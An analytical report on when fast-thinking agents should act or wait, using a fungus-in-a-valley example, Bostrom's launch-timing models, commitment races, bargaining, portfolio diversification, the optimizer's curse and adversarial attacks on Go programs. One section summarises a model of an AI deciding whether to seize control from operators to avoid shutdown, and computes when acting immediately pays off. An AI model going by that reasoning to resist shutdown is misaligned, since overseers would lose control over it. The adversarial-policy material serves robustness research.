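Premise 4 of the argument from speed is that an agent loses something by delaying. It nearly always does, if only because the benefit arrives later. But the agent should act now only if it would lose more by waiting than it would gain. So far this report has mostly compared the loss and gain for one fixed delay, such as two days for a leaf. An agent that can act at any time also has to decide how long to wait.

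### How long to wait

Suppose the mind in charge of the wheat has bred an insect that eats the fungus. Nobody could recall the insects, so the mind gets only one attempt. If it waits T years before releasing them, its chance of success is p(T), which rises as it learns more. Meanwhile it might lose the opportunity, perhaps because the fungus escapes from the valley. The hazard rate, h, is the chance of this per year. The prize also shrinks at a rate c, because the fungus keeps killing wheat. If success today is worth 1, and failure and a lost opportunity are both worth 0, a plan to act after T years is worth

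V(T) = p(T) · e^(−hT) · e^(−cT)

The second factor is the chance that the opportunity still exists, and the third is the share of the prize that is left. V(T) stops rising when

p′(T) / p(T) = h + c

where p′(T) is how fast the chance of success is rising. So the mind should wait as long as its chance of success is growing, in percentage terms, faster than the opportunity and the prize are shrinking.

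For example, let p(T) = 1 − 0.5e^(−T/2), and let c be negligible. The mind would have a 50% chance of success if it acted now, 70% if it waited a year and 89% if it waited three years.

| Hazard rate per year | Best wait | Chance of success when it acts | Chance of success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 years | 99.8% | 99% |
| 1% | 6.5 years | 98% | 92% |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 83% | 67% |
| 20% | 1.1 years | 71% | 57% |
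| 50% or more | None | 50% | 50% |

The last column allows for the chance of losing the opportunity during the wait. (The rate applies continuously, so a hazard rate of 50% a year means a 39% chance of losing the opportunity within a year.)

If the risk of failure shrinks at a steady rate r, which is 0.5 in this example, the mind should act when that risk has fallen to h/(h + r), where h is the hazard rate. Two agents with the same plan can therefore disagree about when to carry it out. A company that expects a rival to ruin it, with h at 20%, should act when the risk of failure falls to 29%. The town where it operates, with h at 1%, would want it to wait until the risk fell to 2%.

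In the table, failure is no worse than a lost opportunity. If failure would instead do as much harm as success would do good, the best wait at a hazard rate of 1% rises to 7.9 years. Even at a rate of 50%, the mind should wait 1.4 years instead of acting at once.

Thinking speed matters only through its effect on p, h and c. If all of the improvement in p came from thinking, then at a hazard rate of 1%, a mind that thought a million times faster than a human would do 34 years' worth of thinking in 18 minutes and act. If the improvement came entirely from watching insects breed, the mind would still wait six and a half years.

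In a mixed case, thinking could remove half of the risk of failure and the rest would need field trials. At a hazard rate of 1%, the mind would then act only slightly sooner, after 5.1 years. But the hazard rate above which it should act almost at once would fall from 50% to 17%, because it would have less left to learn. A fast mind might also reduce the hazard, for example by organising road closures, while a fast rival would increase it.

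### Move fast, then pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies similar mathematics to the human decision of when to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone. He compares launching one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if a launch succeeds. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

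The best choice changes if people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. They should then launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk is shrinking. This is almost the same as h/(h + r), with ordinary death as the hazard. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these delays:

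| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon finishes the job. The longest waits come in between.

Safety research may also speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, followed by diminishing returns. In many of the cases modelled, the best strategy is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it.

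If people can also test the system, they shouldn't fix a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's version with tests, a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail each test, so the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing.

These results are based only on the interests of people alive today. Bostrom also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers. He doesn't recommend any particular policy on the basis of the models alone.

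### Impatient and patient minds

An agent that discounts the future gives less weight to a benefit the later it arrives. One might expect this always to favour acting sooner, but Bostrom found that it can have either effect. Here are the best delays in the same model when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

| Quality of life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% discount per year |
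|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Ten times better | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

If success only makes life longer, most of the benefit is centuries away, while a failed launch would kill people now. Discounting the future shrinks the benefit more than the risk, so it favours waiting. But if success would also make life much better straight away, an impatient person wants that improvement soon.

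When a fast mind should act also depends on whether it discounts the future by subjective or external time. Suppose it gives each subjective year 1% less weight than the one before. If it thinks a million times faster than a human, the weight it gives to the future halves every 36 minutes of external time. In the timing rule, this raises c to about 10,000 a year. The chance of success in the insect example never grows faster than 50% a year, so the mind would never wait for a field trial.

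But a wheat harvest two days away would matter to such a mind only about 10⁻²⁴ times as much as one today, so it would ignore the valley and do whatever brought a reward within the hour. If it discounted by 1% per external year instead, a two-day wait would reduce the harvest's value to it by only about one part in 18,000. Two minds with the same thinking speed could therefore differ enormously in how long they were willing to wait.

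An agent that doesn't discount the future at all might be far more patient than any human. Bostrom notes that an earlier essay, "Astronomical Waste", showed that very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction and future generations count as much as people alive today. Suppose a civilisation hopes to settle other galaxies and loses a billionth of what it could reach for each year it waits. Waiting up to 11 million years would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success from 90% to 91%.

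Such patience makes sense only if there is something to gain by waiting and almost no danger in the meantime. With the insect's learning curve, an agent that lost only a billionth of the prize each year should act after 39 years, because by then it would have almost nothing left to learn. If the civilisation had a one-in-a-million chance of destruction each year, it would have only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of surviving an 11-million-year wait.

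### Now or never

In some situations nothing improves while the agent waits. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that its operators might shut down and that could take control from them to prevent this. In abstract terms, an agent earns 1 unit per step, and at each step there is a chance p that its income stops for good. It can remove this danger permanently by paying C and giving up one step's income. It values each step at γ times the one before. Then

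never acting = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

acting now = γ / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, never acting is worth 50.25 and acting now is worth 99 − C. The agent should therefore act if C is less than 48.75.

Saklakov argues that the agent should act either immediately or never. To see why, consider a plan to wait n steps and then act:

value of waiting = never + (γ(1 − p))ⁿ × (now − never)

If acting now is better than never acting, each step of waiting loses part of the gain, here about 2%. If acting now is worse than never acting, so is acting later.

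A patient agent has more reason to act in this model, because it cares more about the income it would protect. With γ at 0.5, the agent wouldn't give up anything to remove the danger, even if p were 50%. So patience can lead an agent to act at once when it faces a constant danger, or to wait when it has a lot to learn.

Saklakov assumes that the action always succeeds and that its cost never changes, and acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting could improve either. The agent also already knows how great the danger is. If any of these assumptions is false, waiting can be best again. Here is an example with C at 20:

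| | Act now | Wait ten steps, then decide | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saklakov's assumptions | 79.0 | 73.8 | 50.3 |
| Chance of success rises from 80% to 90% | 59.2 | 65.7 | 50.3 |
| Even chance that there is no danger, with the truth known after ten steps | 79.0 | 86.9 | 75.1 |

Saklakov concludes that a capable AI with long-term goals would by default take control if its values weren't aligned with human ones. Even if such an AI would want control, Saklakov's model is weak evidence that it would act immediately, because a real AI could expect its abilities, its information and its operators' plans to change.

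### The fear of being second

The hazard in the insect example comes from nature. When a hazard comes from another agent, it depends partly on what that agent expects.

Saklakov also considers a version in which the operators can act first. If the AI would lose nothing by taking control, and both sides know this, the operators do best to shut it down before it can. If the AI would lose by taking control, peace is possible but not certain, since either side might still attack if it expected the other to.

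In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether rational calculation could turn a small chance of attack into a large one, as each side fears what the other fears. In a simple example of how this could happen, two sides each get 100 from peace and 40 if both attack. If only one attacks, the other gets 0, and the attacker gets an amount that only it knows, equally likely to be anything from 10 to 110.

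At first, a side wants to attack only if it would get more than 100, and the chance of that is 10%. But a 10% risk of being attacked makes holding back less attractive, so a side now attacks if it would get more than about 96. That raises the chance to 14%, which makes both sides more nervous again, and so on until the chance settles at 20%.

If the unknown amount is between 60 and 110 instead, the chance of attack rises from 20% to 40%, then 73% and finally 100%. Both sides attack, even though most sides of either kind would have preferred peace.

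Fast thinking doesn't prevent this, because the sides aren't making a mistake that more thought would correct. Two fast minds would reach the same conclusion sooner. They might use the extra time to find a way to reassure each other, but each would need evidence about the other that it could trust.

One remedy is to make being attacked first less disastrous. If a side that holds back and is attacked keeps 35 instead of 0, the chance of attack in the second case rises only from 20% to 23%. Schelling argues similarly in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a side whose nuclear forces can survive an attack doesn't have to launch them at the first alarm.

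The opportunity to attack first may also depend on an unreliable warning. In Schelling's *The strategy of conflict*, a warning system might mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. Spending more on the system can reduce both kinds of mistake, but on a fixed budget, guarding more strictly against one usually makes the other more likely. Thinking faster helps only if the radar signal contains enough information to tell a plane from a seagull.

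### Committing before thinking

Sometimes the advantage goes to whoever first makes an irreversible commitment. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, unless the other has just done the same.

Suppose two equally fast minds, each responsible for one country's wheat, have to divide ten lorryloads of the only fungicide that works. If they can't agree, the fungicide spoils. Normally they would take five loads each. But if one mind commits first to taking eight loads or nothing, the other does best to accept two. If both commit to eight or nothing, neither gets any.

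Let q be the chance that the other mind commits. Committing is worth 8(1 − q) loads, while not committing is worth 5(1 − q) + 2q, so committing is better if q is below 60%. If both minds follow the same policy and neither could gain by changing its own, each commits 60% of the time. Each can then expect only 3.2 loads, and the fungicide spoils 36% of the time.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences have an incentive to make commitments like these as early as possible. Such agents give in to credible threats, so they gain by making threats before they learn of anyone else's. They might therefore commit before they have thought carefully about what to commit to.

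Coming first in this race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not necessarily on acting earlier by the clock. An agent gains by committing to a plan if it can predict that its rival will work out this commitment and give in, even if the two never communicate. An agent that thinks faster could lose by using its extra time to study its rival's plans before settling its own.

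Good's theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because here learning something can change the outcomes of the agent's options. In the fungicide example, committing to take eight benefits the agent only because the other mind will learn of the commitment and give in. If it were known that the other mind couldn't learn of any commitment, that mind would keep asking for five, and demanding eight would only make the fungicide spoil.

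The main danger is that two agents make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, they can't avoid a war that neither wanted.

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky answers that only foolish agents would give in to such commitments. If two agents are splitting $10 and one demands $6 when $5 would be fair, the other can accept with a probability of slightly less than 5/6. The agent making the demand then expects a little less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more. This policy also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If the other side sincerely thought that $5.50 was fair, the deal would fail only about 9% of the time.

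This works well when there is one sum to divide and the agent knows what is fair. Another commenter doubts that anyone knows how to extend it to a general theory of decisions. Kokotajlo agrees that rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but isn't confident that people will build such agents. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

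A forum post from 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that agents could escape the race by not simulating each other until they had committed. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

### Bargains that need ignorance

Information can also do harm without any threats if it arrives before people have agreed to share a risk. Suppose the fungus will reach one of two farms this year, each equally likely, and nobody can stop it. The farm it reaches will produce 25 units of wheat and the other 100. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the wheat they end up with. These numbers come from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026).

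| | Wheat for each farmer | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 or 25 | 7.5 |
| Agree to share equally | 62.5 | 7.9 |
| Learn which farm it is, then bargain | 100 or 25 | 7.5 |

Both farmers gain by agreeing to share while neither knows where the fungus will go. Once they know, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Each would therefore give up as much as 6.25 units to keep anyone from announcing where it will go before they sign.

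Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, set out the economics behind such cases. In one passage, a knowledgeable outsider offers to tell a whole community which future it will face, and Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for the information. *social value of homo economicus* (2009), a blog post that quotes the passage, objects that this goes against common sense. That objection holds if people can use the information to produce more, since farmers who knew where the fungus was going might plant something else. But if nothing can change the total harvest, knowing early only affects who gets what.

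Information can help and harm people at the same time. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that people can be worse off overall if they are able to learn how likely they are to cause accidents. Learning this helps them take suitable precautions, but insurers may then treat them as a bad risk.

If the farmers can sign before they learn the answer, they can share the risk and still use the information. They do best to commit early, even though they expect to learn more, because they can agree only while they don't know the answer.

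Forethought, a research organisation, applies this to two great powers that don't know which of them advanced AI will favour. In its example, the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about the logarithm of what they control, so each tenfold increase matters equally. At even odds, each would value the contest no more than a guaranteed 100 units, so an even split of 5,000 each would be far better for both. Forethought measures the gain from a deal as the resources left after giving each side just enough to accept:

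| Chance that the stronger side wins | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Neither side can expect its odds of winning to move in a particular direction, because if it could, it would already have changed its estimate. But news that moves the odds away from 50% in either direction reduces the gain from a deal. Forethought proves that, whatever the current odds, the expected gain can only stay the same or shrink as news arrives. Two fast minds might very quickly work out who would win, so they could have little time to agree on a deal.

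This argument assumes that both powers agree about the odds, that without a deal one of them will win almost everything, and that both will keep their promises. The last assumption is the least secure, because a power that later became confident of winning would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Forethought suggests that AI systems could help monitor and enforce it, but acknowledges that such methods would be new and largely untested.

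People can also make early agreements that are unwise even given what they know at the time. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Many people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A fast mind would understand an ordinary share certificate better than those sellers did. But it could still misjudge the value of something nobody had seen before, or find out later that it had wanted the wrong things.

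Forethought therefore proposes limits on early agreements. Society could let people commit no more than, say, 10% of their future claims, or allow an impartial judge to cancel an agreement that was clearly unwise when they made it. Two powers could agree to share only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years, and negotiate again near the end of that time. The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But a deadline weakens the insurance, because by then each side may know which is stronger, and both have a reason to race for a better position before the talks.

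## When a crude action is the rational one

Shutting off a town's water, closing the roads around a valley and clearing a strip of wheat on every side are crude actions. They aren't tailored to the details of the problem, and a caretaker or a farmer could have thought of them. Each can still be the best choice available. But calling a crude action rational should be a claim that can be false, so it needs a specific supporting reason, and any such reason may not hold in a given case.

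| Reason for a crude action | Example | When the reason fails |
|---|---|---|
| It does tolerably well whatever the truth is | Using a fungicide that works fairly well on many fungi | One possibility becomes likely enough to target, or the truth is something the mind never considered |
| It buys time | Closing the roads | Nothing useful arrives in the time gained, or the delay does more harm than the news is worth |
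| It is a cheap test | Spraying one row of wheat to see what happens | The mind would take the same next step whatever happened |
| The details are mostly noise | Giving every field the same dose | The data are good enough to separate real differences from noise |

Suppose the fungus could be any of ten kinds, all equally likely. A specialised fungicide is worth 100 against its own kind and nothing against the others, so it is worth 10 on average. A general one is worth 50 against all ten. The mind should use the general one unless it becomes more than 50% confident that the fungus is one particular kind. But if there is also a 30% chance that the fungus is an eleventh kind that no fungicide affects, the general one is worth only 35 on average, and closing the roads might be better.

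The delay from closing the roads is useful only if the mind uses it to get the leaf, and spraying one row is a useful test only if the result could change what the mind does next. A crude action can also help by coming first, as when two minds race to claim the fungicide, but not if the other side has already committed.

It is less obvious why ignoring details would ever help, since a mind with plenty of time to think could consider them all.

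### Fitting the noise

Suppose the valley has 100 fields, each with its own best dose of fungicide. The best doses have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 2 litres. A test on a small plot estimates a field's best dose with an error that has a standard deviation of 6 litres. The harm from a wrong dose grows with the square of its distance from the best dose.

The mind could give each field the dose its own test indicates, give every field the average of all the tests, or give each field a dose between the two.

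| Tests per field | Average squared error, own dose for each field | Same dose everywhere | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

With one test per field, fully tailored doses do about eight times as much harm as a single dose. Most of the difference between one field's result and another's is error, and tailoring turns that error into wrong doses. In general, if the true values vary with a standard deviation of τ and each test has an error with a standard deviation of σ, tailoring beats a single dose only when the number of tests per field is more than

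σ² / τ²

which is 9 here. If each test takes two weeks and a field has room for one at a time, nine tests take 18 weeks, however fast the mind thinks.

The compromise is always at least as good as either extreme, so the ideal choice is never completely crude. But with one test per field, the best compromise moves only a tenth of the way from the average to the field's own result, so an observer could hardly tell it from a crude rule. It reduces the error from 4.3 to 3.9, and if mixing a hundred different doses takes any real effort, the mind should use one dose for every field.

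### Equal shares

Investors face the same problem when they divide money among shares or funds. In theory, they should calculate the mix with the best balance of return and risk. The calculation uses each asset's expected return, how much that return varies and how closely it moves with the returns of the other assets, all of which investors have to estimate from past data. The crude alternative, known as 1/N, is to ignore the data and put an equal amount into each of the N assets.

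*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 models from investment theory, using seven sets of actual returns. No model was consistently better than equal division on return relative to risk, return after a penalty for risk, or the amount of trading required.

The 2006 draft, *1/N*, shows how the theoretical advantage of optimising is lost in practice. Each month, the simplest optimising model estimated its inputs from the previous ten years of data and used them to set the mix of investments for the next month. The table gives its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

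| Monthly returns | Best mix, chosen with hindsight | Equal shares | Mix estimated from past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value, with four market factors | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.003 |

So a much better mix than equal shares existed in every case, but the investor couldn't identify it in advance.

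DeMiguel and colleagues give an extreme example of how this happens. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and they move almost exactly together. The best mix is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the model's solution is to put 635% of the money into the first asset, funded by short-selling the second for 535%. The error of one percentage point raises the standard deviation from 20% to 26%, while the true expected return stays at 8%.

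How much data would the optimising model need to win? If the investor knows everything except the expected returns, the answer is simple. The number of months must be more than

N / (S² − E²)

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best mix and E is that of equal shares. With ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, which resemble those of the US stock market, 25 assets need about 3,100 months. Estimating the other quantities as well adds somewhat more. The published paper gives around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, which is 250 and 500 years.

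The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the 500-year figure famous, but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research behind it is less clear-cut. The figure depends heavily on how much better the best mix is. If the ratios were 0.40 and 0.20, the same formula would give only 208 months for 25 assets, or about 17 years. The optimising models also did better with few assets, because they had less to estimate. An investor doesn't have to ignore all the data, either. Some of the more successful models ignored past average returns, which are very hard to estimate, but still used data on how assets move together.

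Later work mostly supports the finding. Gelmini and Uberti's *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. No strategy beat equal shares on every dataset and measure, but more strategies than before did so on some. The simplest optimising model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on US stocks grouped by size and book value, compared with 0.19 for equal shares. On US industries, its ratio was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal shares. Li's *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* points out that the choice of datasets can bias comparisons that use only a few.

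Other researchers think the original test was unfair because its design put optimisation at an inherent disadvantage, according to *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025).

Equal shares can do well for two reasons. The first is that they may be close to the best mix. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that they are when there are many assets, one common factor drives all their returns, and the remaining risks average out. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) gives a different condition, under which equal shares have the lowest possible variance, and finds that real data often come close to meeting it. In such cases, more data wouldn't improve the mix much.

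The second reason is that equal shares may be far from the best mix but still beat a bad estimate of it, as *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out. In that case, an investor with enough data to estimate the best mix well should stop using equal shares.

A mind that thought a million times faster than a person could do all of these calculations almost instantly, but it would still have the same ten years of returns. Recording prices every second would help to show how assets move together, but it wouldn't help much with estimating the average return, because an asset's average growth over ten years depends only on its first and last prices. Most of these models used little besides past returns, though, and a superintelligence could also read company accounts and news. These studies don't show how much it would gain from them. Yuan and Zhou got substantially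 better results by combining equal shares with portfolios chosen by machine learning, though they warn that such gains may not last.

### The plan that looks best

When a mind compares many plans using noisy estimates and picks the one with the highest estimated value, it is also likely to have overestimated that plan. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who chooses this way should expect the chosen plan to turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased.

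The proof takes only a few lines. Let w be the plan that looks best and b the plan that really is best. The estimate for w is at least as high as the estimate for b, but the true value of w is no higher than that of b. Therefore

estimate(w) − true value(w) ≥ estimate(b) − true value(b)

The estimate for b is unbiased, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so on average it can't be negative.

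The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's examples, in which all the plans are equally good and each estimate has an independent error. With three plans, the expected disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors, and with ten it is 1.54 times. With 30, it is about twice the standard deviation, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

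Suppose the mind knows that closing the roads is worth 40. It could instead choose among more complicated plans that are each actually worth 30, but its estimates of their worth have errors with a standard deviation of 10.

| Complicated plans compared | Average estimate for the one that looks best | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 45 | 30 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 30 |
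| 1,000,000 | 79 | 30 |

With three plans to compare, the mind would usually close the roads. With a million, it would almost certainly choose a plan worth 10 less than closing the roads, while expecting it to be worth nearly twice as much. If it took its estimates at face value, thinking of more plans would make its choice worse, contrary to premise 2 of the argument from speed.

Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the result of an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power. A fast mind could therefore remove errors caused by computational uncertainty, but not those caused by empirical uncertainty.

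Disappointment also doesn't always mean the choice was wrong. If three plans have true values of −2, 0 and 2, and the errors in the mind's estimates have a standard deviation of 1, it picks the best plan 92% of the time. It still overestimates the plan it picks by 0.21 on average, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. (Their original paper gave 0.05 because of a simulation error.) The disappointment is also smaller when a shared mistake shifts every estimate in the same direction, because picking the highest estimate then does less to select for error.

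### Corrected estimates

A proper Bayesian would not take the estimates at face value, and Smith and Winkler recommend correcting them in the same way as the fungicide doses. If plans of this sort have an average value of A, their true values have a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate has an error with a standard deviation of σ, then

corrected value = A + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − A)

An agent that chooses the plan with the highest corrected value shouldn't be disappointed on average, if its figures for A, τ and σ are right.

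The correction also removes the harm from considering more plans. In the table, the complicated plans are all equally good, so τ is zero and every corrected value is 30. The mind closes the roads whether it has thought of three other plans or a million. If the plans did differ in value, with a τ of 10, the best-looking of a million would have a corrected value of about 64, so the mind should choose it and would have gained a lot by searching.

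If every estimate is equally accurate and the plans come from the same group, the correction moves all the values towards the average by the same proportion and doesn't change their order. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that when some estimates are less accurate than others, a plan with a lower but more accurate estimate may rank above one with a higher estimate after the correction.

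For example, suppose treatments for wheat diseases have an average value of 40, with a standard deviation of 15. The mind estimates that a familiar fungicide is worth 60, with an error of 5, and that a new mixture designed for this particular fungus is worth 80, with an error of 30. The familiar fungicide's corrected value is 58 and the mixture's is 48, so the mind should use the familiar one.

The correction often favours simple choices, because people usually have more experience with them and their results depend on fewer guesses. But it would favour a complicated treatment with a long record over a simple one that had never been tried.

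Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this correction are supposed to come from. One answer is to use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates A and τ from the whole group of plans. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) says that Smith and Winkler used this method, and that the blogger did too, in a similar paper a year later. But the mind has to decide which plans belong in the group, which isn't obvious for a disease nobody has seen before.

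Bayesian methods also differ in how far they move an estimate. DeMiguel and colleagues found that one well-known Bayesian model did only slightly better than the simplest optimising model, and usually did worse than dividing the money equally among the assets. The Bayesian model still gave too much weight to past average returns. So a mind can apply a Bayesian correction and still be overconfident.

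Ben-Haim offers an alternative that needs less information. The mind decides what result it needs, then chooses the plan whose estimate could be furthest wrong without the result falling short:

robustness = (estimate − requirement) / uncertainty

If the valley needs a treatment worth at least 50, the familiar fungicide is the safer choice, with a robustness of (60 − 50)/5 = 2 against (80 − 50)/30 = 1 for the mixture. If nothing below 70 would save the harvest, the familiar fungicide is expected to fail and the mind should try the mixture. The mixture becomes the more robust choice once the requirement rises above 56. A desperate situation can therefore justify a more complicated plan, even if the mind has learned nothing more about it.

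### What an onlooker can infer

Suppose people in the valley see the mind close the roads and then apparently do nothing for two days. They don't know what it has calculated. Should they assume it has a good reason?

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes an idea of Yudkowsky's that applies to sufficiently capable agents. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much by its own preferences as the best strategy you can think of. If you think Y would serve such an agent's goals better than X, you should expect it not to do X. If it does X anyway, you should conclude that Y has a flaw you missed or that X is better than you thought.

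Arbital uses chess to illustrate efficiency. If a modern chess program makes a move that an ordinary player finds strange, the player should assume that the move is good, because they can't find a better one by thinking about the board. Arbital doesn't extend this to the best human players, who might still sometimes find a better move than the program's. It says that nobody knows of an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity outside very narrow domains, such as noughts and crosses.

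An efficient agent can still lack information. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. An efficient agent could therefore shut off a water supply because it lacked a test result, or act on a guess that turned out to be wrong.

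Efficiency is also relative to the agent's own preferences. If an efficient mind closes the roads, the people in the valley can infer that doing so serves its goals, but not that it serves theirs. If it waits, the reason might be that it is collecting evidence, that it is patient, or that it doesn't care about the wheat.

One commenter on Arbital's page objects that efficiency amounts to being smarter than people in every way. Discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways, and the commenter doesn't think the safety problem changes much when the last human advantage disappears. Someone replies that the idea is plausible for an agent with enough "raw cognitive power", but concedes that it is often a stronger assumption than the argument needs.

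A strange move from an agent that seems very capable is still more likely to be sound than not, but it is some evidence that the agent is less capable than it seemed. Suppose an onlooker is 95% confident that an agent is efficient at handling crop diseases. An efficient agent would make a move that looks this crude 5% of the time, and a flawed one would do so half of the time. After seeing the move, the onlooker should be about 66% confident that the agent is efficient.

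### Slack moves and real blunders

The board game Go is a good test of this, because programs that play much better than people have made both kinds of strange move. Both players can see the whole board, so any uncertainty a program has about the position is computational. Players score by surrounding territory and can capture stones by surrounding them completely.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. DeepMind had trained it to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, so when it was ahead it often made moves that looked slack because they gave away points. If one move gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point, and another gives a 95% chance of winning by twenty, AlphaGo should play the first. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in a game decided by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but that margin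 was a poor measure of how well it had played.

AlphaGo also made real mistakes. In the game it lost, Lee played an unexpected move in the centre, and AlphaGo answered badly. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the mistake came at move 79, but AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning didn't fall until about move 87. It then played several moves that commentators correctly judged to be plainly bad. Someone who had learned from the earlier games to trust every odd move would have trusted these too.

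Wang, Gleave and colleagues later found a much more serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to surround one of its groups with a ring of stones, then surrounded that ring from outside. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

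A member of the team, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. Pelrine was a strong amateur, but well below the level normally needed to beat such a program.

KataGo's losses are also evidence about speed. It lost more than 97% of games when it examined 4,096 positions per move. When Wang and colleagues let it examine ten million, about 2,400 times as many, it still lost about 72%. The extra computation helped, but KataGo used most of it to search with the same faulty judgement about rings.

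In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, then trained new attackers against each of them:

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions built to resemble the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

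These results count against a short proof by another Arbital commenter. The commenter assumes that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about and would be better than people at predicting its own errors, and concludes that people could never predict an error it had missed. But a system that is superhuman at a task may not be better than people at predicting its own errors. KataGo is far better than people at Go, yet people can still predict that it will misjudge a ring.

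KataGo is a narrow program that can't reflect on why it keeps losing, so a superintelligence might well notice and fix such a weakness. The attackers also needed a lot of practice against KataGo to find it. These percentages therefore overstate the chance that a strange move in an ordinary game is a blunder. A blunder is more likely if someone has had the chance to steer the program into an unusual position, or if the situation is unlike anything in its training, as a new fungus might be.

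### Telling the two apart

To tell whether a crude action was reasoned or a blunder, people can start with what the agent knew at the time. KataGo had the full board position, so missing evidence can't excuse the loss of the ring. The mind that shut off the water supply lacked evidence when it acted, which does excuse the crudeness of its action.

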